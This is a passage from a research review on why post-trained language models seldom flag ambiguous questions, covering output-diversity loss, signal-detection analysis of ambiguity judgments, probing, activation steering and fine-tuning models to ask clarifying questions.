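The narrowing also depends on what a model learns from. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

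| Version | Lost in training on example answers | Change in training on preferred answers | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | 38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity. Think, which reasons at length before answering, was trained on the outputs of only two other models, while Instruct's example answers came from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all of the base model's diversity. None of the tasks tests ambiguous prompts, so a second reading could disappear from the output at a different stage.

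Stopping Think from reasoning before it answered did not bring the diversity back, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the model's weights. This rules out the answer's format as the cause, but it doesn't show where in the model the alternatives are lost, because the weights determine both the activations and the output.

### Does a reply mention the other possibilities?

A model that favours one reading could still tell the user about the others. In *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash answered 24 questions about unclear social situations, such as what it means if a date laughs all evening but leaves without mentioning another meeting. The researchers report that only 9 of the 72 replies acknowledged the uncertainty, avoided settling on one explanation and gave no advice that presupposed one.

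Even fewer replies seem to have met this standard, judging by the published counts. Gemini gave such advice in all 24 replies, GPT-4o in 23 and Claude in 16, so nine replies lacked it, eight from Claude and one from GPT-4o. But the researchers judged that 22 of Claude's 24 replies used cautious words while favouring a single explanation. Those 22 must include at least six of Claude's eight replies without advice, so at most three of the 72 replies, two from Claude and one from GPT-4o, could have met every condition.

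However, the conditions are strict, and one author did all the coding. Only 29 replies (40%) settled on a single account of what had happened. One reply counted as closing the question because it recommended a gentle, direct conversation with a friend who owed money, though that is arguably a good way to find out what the friend is thinking. The prompts are also clearly worded, unlike an ambiguous use of "bank", and the uncertainty is about another person's motives. The replies, all from March 2025, are evidence about how those assistants handled uncertainty in general, and only indirectly about how they interpret ambiguous wording.

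Mo and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether a Chinese phrase was ambiguous and told it to reason step by step. The phrase can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". The model wrote out both readings, called the first more common, and answered that the phrase was not ambiguous.

### Are the other readings gone from the activations?

That example shows that a post-trained model can still produce a reading that its final answer leaves out. Work on random choices gives similar evidence. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models describe a distribution correctly when asked but collapse to one answer when asked to draw from it at random, and that this collapse worsens at every stage of post-training. The small Qwen3 model that Saparina and Lapata trained learned to list most of the valid answers without being given the readings.

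These results make it unlikely that post-training erases the ability to find a second reading, but they don't show that the activations contain that reading when the model gives its usual single answer. A model told to reason step by step may work out the alternative only while reasoning, by going back to the prompt. Even a 100-to-0 split in the translations shows only that the final state before the deciding word strongly favours one reading. An earlier layer could still contain the other. Studies of output therefore can't establish whether post-training removes readings from the activations or only keeps them out of the answer.

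Researchers could use the Olmo 3 checkpoints to compare t directly across training stages, layer by layer, for open sentences such as the one about the visitor and the bat. They would have to recalculate h_A and h_B for each checkpoint, because training can change the directions that represent the two meanings. A probe fitted on the base model might then fail even if the later model still represented both. Suppose t stays near 0.5 in the middle layers while the share of continuations about the club falls from 50% to zero. If removing the club-specific part of the middle-layer activations still changed the answer to a later question, the model would still represent the club reading after post-training, and only its output would have narrowed. If t instead moved to 0 in the middle layers at the same stage as the share of club continuations, post-training would have changed the representation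 itself.

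## Why does ambiguity that can be decoded not show in the answer?

Post-trained models can often find a second reading when asked for one, but seldom mention it otherwise. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie measured this gap on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. They asked ten models to answer each question and, in a separate task, to judge whether it was ambiguous, with a definition of ambiguity in the prompt.

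Eight of the ten models classified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when the models had to respond to these questions, seven answered more than 95% of them, and the other three answered 86 to 93%. Requests for clarification made up no more than 4.9% of any model's responses.

The table gives the results in percent. The measure d′ in the fourth column follows from the two columns before it.

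| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | d′ | Asked for clarification (ambiguous) | Asked for clarification (clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
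| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 0.63 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 0.19 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

All ten models are older than the current generation. One appendix table lists the Claude models as version 4.5 instead of 3.5, so it isn't certain which versions these figures describe.

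### Do the models know that the questions are ambiguous?

GPT-4.1 flagged three quarters of the ambiguous questions, but also half of the clear ones. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence it needs before it flags one (the threshold, or criterion). Both affect figures like these.

Suppose a model has an internal score for how ambiguous a question seems, and calls the question ambiguous if the score is above the threshold. The scores for ambiguous and clear questions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Let H be the share of ambiguous questions that the model flags and F the share of clear ones. Then

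d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and is 0 for guessing. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive value means that the model is reluctant to speak up.

For GPT-4.1, d′ is 0.690 − 0.045 = 0.645, which is weak. Even with the best possible threshold, a model with this d′ would correctly classify only about 63% of an even mix of ambiguous and clear questions. The margin of error for most of the models is about 0.16 at this sample size, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Qwen models can't be distinguished from guessing.

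The hit rate alone is misleading. GPT-4 flagged 15% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4o flagged 80%, but their sensitivity is almost the same. They differ in their thresholds for flagging a question (c = 1.30 for GPT-4 and −0.58 for GPT-4o).

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found similar differences when models had to decide whether a situation called for action. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral, so the threshold can vary a great deal between closely related models.

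Whether a d′ of 0.65 counts as "knowing" depends on the definition. For factual questions, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair correct answers with incorrect ones and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They call this knowledge external if the scores come from the model's output probabilities and internal if they come from its intermediate computations. For ambiguity, the equivalent is the share of pairs in which the ambiguous question scores above the clear one, which is the AUROC. A d′ of 0.645 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68. By this measure, GPT-4.1 has some external knowledge of ambiguity and Qwen2.5 14B has practically none. Su and Cardie recorded no activations, so their results can't show whether the models have more internal knowledge than external.

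Models can also call a question ambiguous for different reasons than annotators do. Among the ambiguous questions they flagged, most models relied more than people did on names shared by several people or things, and less on scope. An example of ambiguous scope is "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent or a single battle.

### What changes when the model has passages to read?

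Su and Cardie repeated both tasks with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Sensitivity, or how well a model separates ambiguous questions from clear ones, rose in nine of the ten models, and its median went from 0.39 to about 0.65. GPT-4o flagged fewer ambiguous questions (62.4% instead of 80.3%), but the share of clear questions it flagged fell even more, from 61.9% to 35.8%. Su and Cardie nevertheless conclude that the passages don't help models recognise ambiguous questions and mainly push them towards the answer "unambiguous". Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from the labels, because whether a question counts as clear depends on the retrieved passages.

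The models asked clarifying questions even less often when given passages. The rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9 to 2.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.3 to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, so worse recognition of ambiguity can't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long passage gives a model enough evidence to commit to one reading however the question is worded.

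### How reliable is the low rate of clarifying questions?

The exact rates are uncertain because another model, GPT-5 nano, classified the replies, and its labels contradict one another. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% of the replies should therefore count as "only answered" (an answer with no refusal or clarifying question), but the published figure is 91.7%. The contradictions affect at least 7.5% of the replies, which is more than the highest rate of clarifying questions for any model.

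A model can also show that a question is ambiguous without asking a clarifying question. A reply that names the voice of the snake in each *Jungle Book* film would count as a plain answer, though it would help the user at least as much as a clarifying question. The answering task called for a direct answer, which may have discouraged clarifying questions.

In a further run in the appendix, with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", GPT-4o got 53.6% of the ambiguous questions right, about the same as without the setting (53.4%). It could have got at most 19.7% right if it had refused every question that it classifies as ambiguous when asked. If the setting does what its name suggests, GPT-4o did not act on its own classifications even when it was allowed to refuse.

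### Rival explanations

Probes appear to detect ambiguity far better than these models report it. The probes that separated AmbigQA's original questions from their rewrites were accurate enough to imply a d′ of about 2.6 to 3.3. On the same kind of comparison, the model judgments that Su and Cardie collected give a d′ between 0.2 and 0.64. At least five explanations could account for such a gap, and they lead to different predictions.

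| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The probe finds something the model doesn't use | Changing it in the activations doesn't change how often the model asks |
| The threshold for asking is too high | A clarifying question is more probable after an ambiguous prompt than after a clear one, but rarely probable enough to appear |
| The information is lost on the way to the answer | Probes succeed at the ambiguous words but fail at the last token of the prompt |
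| The model works out the ambiguity only on request | Probes succeed if the prompt asks about ambiguity and fail if it asks for an answer |
| Post-training favours direct answers | Clarifying questions become less probable from the base model to the post-trained one |

Several of these may be true together. Post-training could, for example, act by raising the threshold.

The gap between the probe results and the models' judgments may be smaller than it appears, because the probes may be detecting that the rewrites are longer. The probes and the judgments also come from different models. Researchers need to test the same models both ways, on questions of equal length, before looking for where the information gets lost.

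**A misplaced threshold.** In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but most of this information was already in the model's output. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.89). The model still answered "yes" every time because this difference was always above zero, the threshold for a "yes".

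Subtracting one constant, fitted on other arguments, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average difference from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly zero and largely preserved the ranking.

Villuri and colleagues turn this into a test for any model whose answers are uninformative. If the graded output ranks the cases well, the threshold is the problem. If only the probe ranks them well, the model computes the information but its output doesn't reflect it. If neither does, there may be no information to recover.

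On text questions, the graded output that Chen and colleagues measured was near chance at separating ambiguous questions from clear ones, so moving the threshold would not have helped those models. On a set of questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B tended to rank ambiguous and clear questions the wrong way round (AUROC 0.36), while Gemma-3-27B reached 0.72.

A threshold may matter more in stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on about 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions and 1 of the 425 clear ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was roughly 0.8 when asking, similar to the 0.63 for its judgments, but its criterion (c) was 2.4 instead of 0.2. This fits a far higher threshold for asking than for judging. Haiku asked for clarification as often on clear questions as on ambiguous ones, so its requests don't indicate that it recognised ambiguity. These counts are small, and the judge's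 inconsistent labels make them less certain.

Published reports of a gap between what a probe detects and how the model behaves often omit how often the model declines answerable questions, which is needed to calculate d′. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detects unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, while the model declines only 24.4% of them. If the model also declined 1% of answerable questions, its d′ would be 1.6 and the gap would mainly reflect reluctance to decline, whereas d′ would be zero if it declined 24.4% of them.

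Information about ambiguity may be lost before it reaches the position where the answer begins, or the model may compute it only when the prompt asks about ambiguity. For the telescope sentences, probes could decode the label at the last token of the prompt, so whatever they detected had reached that position. But those prompts asked about ambiguity. Nobody seems to have compared probes on the same questions under a prompt that asks whether the question is ambiguous and one that asks for an answer.

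Su and Cardie favour post-training as the explanation. They argue that annotators reward answers that look helpful, so models learn not to mention ambiguity they detect. Their experiment can't test this, because it includes no base models.

Post-training can also narrow a model's output without any such reward. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to make random choices with stated probabilities. It measured error as total variation distance, which is 0 if the choices match the stated probabilities and 1 if the two don't overlap at all. Post-training raised this error by 0.26 in Mistral 7B and by 0.15 in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's post-training included training on human preferences, but Mistral's developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training a model to imitate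 confident answers may therefore be enough to narrow its output.

Nor does every bias begin in post-training. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already leaned towards "yes" in the logic task, by 2.6 standard deviations.

Rewards can at least teach a model when to ask. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a model could answer, ask or give several answers, and the rewards included a penalty for each option. Before training, a prompted model asked too often on AmbigQA. After training, it answered directly more often and asked mostly about ambiguous queries. The frequent questions before training suggest that models may ask far more often than the other study's 5% maximum when a prompt lists asking as an option.

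### How post-training changes the use of represented information

The closest mechanistic evidence comes from tasks that do not involve ambiguity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI, and English statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", as true or false. Both tasks have known answers, so Laubrock could compare probes with the models' own answers at each stage of training.

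Laubrock measured sensitivity (d′) using the log-odds of the two possible answer words, so a model that always gave the same answer could still have a high d′.

Probes separated human-written from AI-written texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so the information was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style. The models used little of it in their answers. Some d′ values for the answers were below zero, meaning that the models leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. The choice of threshold can't cause this, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the texts.

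Post-training made these answers worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). In comparisons with the same prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18.

For **negated statements**, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but several of these models gave poor answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised the d′ of the answers from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 7B and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus 1.5 8B, where 4.54 was the highest value the test could measure. Probe performance stayed at its maximum.

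So the information was available at the last token all along, and training changed whether the answer reflected it. In both tasks, most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. If clarifying questions follow the same pattern, the main cause would be example conversations in which the assistant answers directly, and rewards would matter less than Su and Cardie suppose.

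### Where the change happens

Laubrock used two interventions to locate the change. One, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, which works because both versions started from the same weights. In the authorship task, the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers were enough to produce the change. When these layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, d′ on the textbook summaries was 0.59, against 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the fine-tuned one. The reverse combination scored −0.50. For negated statements, the repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

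Both authorship hybrids fall outside the range of the two original models, so stitching itself has effects. Stitching shows which weights can transfer the difference to another version, but not necessarily where the model computes it.

The second intervention patched activations between the base and fine-tuned versions. At layer 16, swapping the vectors for the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference in authorship judgments, while swapping those for the text had no effect. In Apertus, the base model's vectors raised the fine-tuned model from −0.04 to 0.41, and the fine-tuned model's vectors lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42.

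From about the middle of the network, then, the change was in the part of the prompt where the model prepares its answer. But fine-tuning had also changed how OLMo 2 represented negated statements. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 vectors for a negated statement into the base model was enough to transfer 82% of the repair, so the base model's upper layers could use the new representation.

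To test whether training data cause such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news articles. Adding the judgments raised d′ on the newspaper segments from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on the chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that mark AI news articles tend to mark human chat messages. Probe results on the texts changed little. But the run without the judgments did not reproduce the decline seen in the official fine-tuned model, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

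### The same design for ambiguity

OLMo 2 and Apertus would suit a study of ambiguity because their developers released a copy after each training stage. The study would need pairs of questions of equal length, such as:

- Who voiced the snake in the Disney film The Jungle Book?
- Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film The Jungle Book?

Only the first question is ambiguous, since Disney made both films. Other pairs should have a year in the ambiguous question. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by detecting years.

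For each copy of the model, researchers would fit probes and measure two graded outputs: the log-odds of "ambiguous" against "clear" when they ask the model for a judgment, and the log-odds of a clarifying question against a direct answer when they don't. The replies should be words rather than arbitrary letters, because when Villuri and colleagues had models answer with "A" or "B", the ranking from Qwen3-4B was almost completely reversed in one condition.

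If post-training only raises the threshold for asking, the log-odds of asking will fall by about the same amount for both kinds of question, and d′ will stay the same. If it changes how the model uses the information, d′ will fall while the probes stay accurate. If the probes work only with the judgment prompt, the model probably doesn't work out the ambiguity until it is asked about it. Base models may seldom produce either reply, so the study would also need a minimum combined probability for the two, such as the 30% Laubrock required.

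Patching could then compare the vectors at the question tokens with those at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply. Suppose the fine-tuned model asks well-aimed clarifying questions again when it is given the base model's vectors at the reply tokens, but not when it is given those at the question tokens. The fine-tuned model would then still represent the ambiguity but fail to use it when it starts to answer.

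To complete the design, researchers would train one group of models on about 2,000 added conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification only when the request is ambiguous. A control group would train on conversations with the same number of clarifying questions, placed at random. Both groups should ask more often, but only the first should get better at choosing when to ask. If the first group's d′ rises and the probe results barely change, the base model already represented the information needed to make that choice. Researchers should also test these models on a different kind of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings, because training on news made the judgments of chat messages worse.

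## Can the internal signal be used to make a model ask or abstain?

Even if a model doesn't act on an ambiguity signal in its activations, researchers could still use the signal. They have tried steering the model with it and letting a probe decide when the model should ask a question. They have also looked for ways to detect ambiguity without probes, and have trained models directly to ask.

### Steering one to three neurons

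The steering experiments in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* used the neurons the probes had identified. GPT-4.1 first sorted each model's replies to ambiguous questions into direct answers and abstentions, which include refusals and requests for clarification. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the main direction of variation among the activations for 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear questions.

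They added this direction to the activations on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly. In separate conditions, they changed only the ambiguity-encoding neurons, only the 100 neurons with the largest probe weights, or the full vector. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model then abstained.

| Dataset | Neurons changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
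|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Ambiguity-encoding (one to three) | 52.0 | 18.0 | 13.2 |
| | Top 100 | 58.2 | 38.4 | 28.8 |
| | All | 62.8 | 68.8 | 53.6 |
| SituatedQA | Ambiguity-encoding (one to three) | 50.4 | 23.8 | 11.6 |
| | Top 100 | 74.0 | 35.4 | 17.6 |
| | All | 93.2 | 73.6 | 56.8 |

Llama's three neurons produced 83% of the full vector's effect on AmbigQA and 54% on SituatedQA. In Mistral and Gemma, the single neuron produced only 20 to 32%.

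Steering could also make the models answer instead of abstain. The researchers subtracted the direction on 500 ambiguous AmbigQA questions on which the model had abstained, again changing only the ambiguity-encoding neurons. Llama then answered 56.2% of them, Mistral 20.2% and Gemma 18.4%. The figures for SituatedQA were similar.

### Does the direction represent ambiguity or abstention?

The researchers conclude that these neurons represent ambiguity and causally affect how models respond to it. However, the two groups of questions behind the steering direction differ in both ambiguity and the model's response. Let **a** be the difference in activations between ambiguous and clear questions, and **r** the difference between abstaining and answering. The contrast between the two groups is then roughly

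**a** + **r**

Adding **r** alone could make a model abstain even if it had no representation of ambiguity. The researchers had the data to separate **a** from **r** and could have steered with each. They could have isolated **a** by comparing the ambiguous and clear questions that the model answered, and **r** by comparing the ambiguous questions it answered with those on which it abstained. They also averaged the activations over all tokens again, so the length difference that may explain their probe results could affect the steering direction too.

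The researchers didn't test steering on clear questions. They only checked that their classifier rarely labels quiz questions as ambiguous, because they intend to steer the model only when the classifier detects ambiguity. If the same steering made Llama abstain on half of all clear questions, its effect would be to increase abstention in general, not just on ambiguous questions.

The researchers also didn't steer random neurons or neurons with equally large activations as a control. The top 100 can't serve as one because they include the ambiguity-encoding neurons. A control is especially important here because the model never abstained on the chosen test questions before steering, so any disturbance could raise the abstention rate but not lower it.

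One result does count against the explanation that adding the direction just disrupts the model in general. When the researchers added it on questions where the model had already abstained, the model still abstained on 92.6 to 98.8% of them. In Llama on AmbigQA, adding the direction changed the behaviour on 1.2% of these questions, while subtracting it changed the behaviour on 56.2%. General disruption wouldn't normally depend so strongly on whether the direction was added or subtracted.

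Another problem is that the judge counts replies such as "I do not have real-time information" as abstentions. Gemma named a prime minister of Iraq before steering, but afterward replied that it had no access to real-time information. Llama replied that it couldn't search for a specific YouTube video. Of the three published examples, only Mistral's says that the answer depends on context, and none asks the user a question. The neurons can evidently shift a model between answering and declining, but it is unclear whether they do this by changing how it represents ambiguity.

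### Steering with more controls

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, included the missing test on clear inputs. They subtracted the average activations for AmbiEnt's clear rewrites from those for the ambiguous originals and steered seven open-weight models with the result, including Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured

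ψ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The steering effect is ψ with the direction added minus ψ with it subtracted. The direction's selectivity is the average steering effect over ambiguous sentences minus the average over clear ones. It would be zero if steering simply made the model say "yes" more often.

The directions were selective in the lower-middle layers, but Nikas and colleagues describe the effect as weak. They chose the layer with the highest selectivity, which makes the effect look larger. In one example, steering caused a false alarm. The model called the question of when the *current* Dalai Lama was born slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though the word "current" rules out the others.

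They then fine-tuned the models while penalising changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions. This improved the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy more than the same procedure with random directions did. But the experiment did not test whether the models ask clarifying questions.

Riedler and colleagues compared activations for two replies to the same picture and question, one that handles the ambiguity and one that commits to a single reading. Since both replies follow the same question, the resulting direction represents a way of responding rather than the ambiguity of the question.

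Steering along this direction did little on its own. On ambiguous ClearVQA questions, Qwen3-VL-8B asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with a prompt telling it to ask when the question was unclear, and 92% with both. But the models then also asked about clear questions. Riedler and colleagues therefore steered towards clarification when a linear probe predicted that the question was ambiguous, and away from it otherwise. Averaged over three models and two datasets, this raised the share of questions handled appropriately from 59.0% to 77.0%. A model that treated every question as ambiguous would score 50%.

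The probe always used Qwen3-VL's activations, even when the researchers were steering one of the other two models, so those models' own ambiguity signals did not affect the decision. For AQuA, where word counts alone did well, a simple text classifier might have worked nearly as well as the probe.

### A probe that decides when to ask

A probe can also control a model without steering. Kamiński and colleagues tested this on their 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. At each turn, a probe trained on other conversations estimated the probability that information was still missing. If the probability was at least 0.5, a fixed instruction made the model ask one clarifying question; otherwise, the model replied as usual.

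The user was simulated. A language model chose the unrevealed fact that answered the question, and the simulated user sent it word for word.

The researchers compared this gate with one that knew the true labels, one that fired equally often but at random, and one that fired until the user had revealed everything. They also tried a recap prompt, which restates all of the user's statements before the model gives its final answer. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with the task done correctly.

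| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap prompt | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate with true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
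| Gate until all is revealed | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.915 |

The probe was good at choosing when to ask. Information was missing on 74 to 88% of the turns where it triggered a question, compared with 54 to 58% for the random gate, and tasks succeeded far more often than with the random gate. But the probe gate clearly beat ordinary generation only in Granite and Gemma. It did worse in Qwen, made no clear difference in Ministral, and never beat the recap prompt.

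Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to how models use clarifications, because better detection would have helped little. The gate with true labels improved success by at most 0.08, and for Qwen it still did worse than ordinary generation. The probe's misses led to premature answers, but models usually corrected them later. In the conversation about Maria's muffins, the probe missed the third turn and Qwen answered $144, then corrected this to $108 when the user mentioned the donated quarter.

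This argument works by elimination, so the remaining loss could have several causes. The model may ask the wrong questions, since in 62 to 77% of the probe-gated conversations it asked at least one that none of the remaining facts could answer. The questions may also stop too early, since the best gate in every model was the one that continued until the user had nothing left to reveal. That gate couldn't be used in practice because it requires the number of remaining facts. The recap prompt's success suggests that models also have trouble combining facts from different turns. Using the probe gate with a recap would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include that combination.

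On single questions, the gate used a probe trained on other kinds of question to decide whether to answer or abstain. It raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points over ordinary generation, but did 5 to 9 points worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary. The main problem was the threshold. In Qwen and Granite, the gate fired on 94 to 99% of maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions, although the probe usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance.

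### Measuring how far the answers scatter

Chen and colleagues detect ambiguity by making small changes to a question and measuring how much the model's answers vary, rather than by using a probe. Fixed rules replace a word with a synonym ("building" with "structure"), expand a contraction, add an opening such as "Quick question", or rephrase the question word. The model answers the original question five times and each changed version once. A second model estimates how well each pair of answers agrees.

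These estimates form a matrix A. With D as the diagonal matrix of A's row sums, the ambiguity score is

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

where the sum is over the eigenvalues λ of I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). If all the answers agree perfectly, U is 1. If they form two groups that agree internally but not with each other, U is 2. The score is therefore roughly a count of distinct answers.

A second version chooses which words to change using the model's internal computations, such as gradients, which identify the words that most affect the answer. The table gives the average AUROC over two sets of text questions and two sets of questions about pictures.

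| Models (text / pictures) | Asking the model | Best method without changes | Fixed rules | Internally guided changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.488 | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-8B / InternVL3-8B | 0.531 | 0.588 | 0.621 | 0.629 |
| Gemma-3-27B (both) | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.613 |

Changing the question helped, but using the model's internals to guide the changes gave no consistent advantage. The averages also don't show how much scores differed between datasets. The two versions scored 0.71 to 0.79 on AQuA but 0.50 to 0.63 on AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage.

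Chen and colleagues use fixed rules because a model's paraphrase may keep only one reading of a question. If a model rewrites "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" as "Which actor voiced Kaa in the 1967 film?", every answer should be Sterling Holloway, and the ambiguity disappears before anyone measures it. On AQuA, model-written paraphrases lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. With these paraphrases, answers to ambiguous questions varied even less than answers sampled for the unchanged questions.

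Fixed rules, which rewrite a question without any understanding of it, can also remove readings. One rule changes "Who won?" to "Which person won?", which excludes a team. Another changes "When" to "At what time", which could turn a question about a date into one about the hour.

The method also fails when the model always picks the same reading. With Gemma on AQuA, it missed 164 ambiguous questions, 69 of which produced at most two different answers across all the changes. If the model takes a question to be about one person in a picture, small changes of wording may not bring out another reading. The method also wrongly flagged 46 unambiguous questions as ambiguous. Of these, 22 were counting questions, where answers can vary because the model is bad at counting.

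These scores aren't comparable with the higher ones, 90% or more, that probes reached on AmbigQA. Those probes were trained on labelled examples and had longer rewrites to detect, and their scores are accuracies, not AUROCs.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) makes a closer comparison by classifying only AmbigQA's original questions, without the rewrites. Classifiers trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, while uncertainty measures based on sampled answers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on the same questions. The activations thus contain more information about ambiguity than the answers reveal, though the classifiers again had the advantage of labelled examples. These activations come from the last token of the generated answer, so a system using them would have to write an answer before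 deciding whether to ask.

### Training models to ask

Fine-tuning can make a small model much better at recognising when to ask. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Granite model classified 96.6% of test questions correctly after fine-tuning, up from 64.8% with a prompt alone. With the same prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1% and GPT-4o scored 79.4%. The training data contained about 3,500 conversations, some of which ended in an ambiguous question. For example, after the assistant had suggested two credit cards, the user asked, "What are the rewards of this credit card?"

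The dataset also includes questions that look ambiguous but aren't. "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has already said they work in the Northeast division. The next table compares these with ambiguous questions in conversations without retrieved documents. The percentages show how often each model called a question ambiguous, and d′ is calculated from them.

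| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions that look ambiguous | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 34.5 | 44.3 | −0.3 |
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 84.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 60.3 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 94.8 | 51.9 | 1.6 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a much lower threshold for calling a question ambiguous. Fine-tuning made Granite much better at telling them apart, so it did more than move the threshold.

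The fine-tuned model scored 100% on conversations with retrieved documents, but it may have learned to spot questions that had been added to a conversation. He and colleagues had added the ambiguous questions to the ends of existing conversations and taken the clear ones from the conversations themselves. In conversations without documents, ambiguous and clear questions are harder to tell apart by origin because both came largely from the same process. A model wrote questions that were meant to be ambiguous, and people sorted them into ambiguous and clear.

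The labels are also less certain for the difficult cases. Two annotators disagreed on 4 of 20 questions that look ambiguous but aren't. The fine-tuned model matched the labels on 96.2% of such questions, so it may have partly learned the dataset's conventions.

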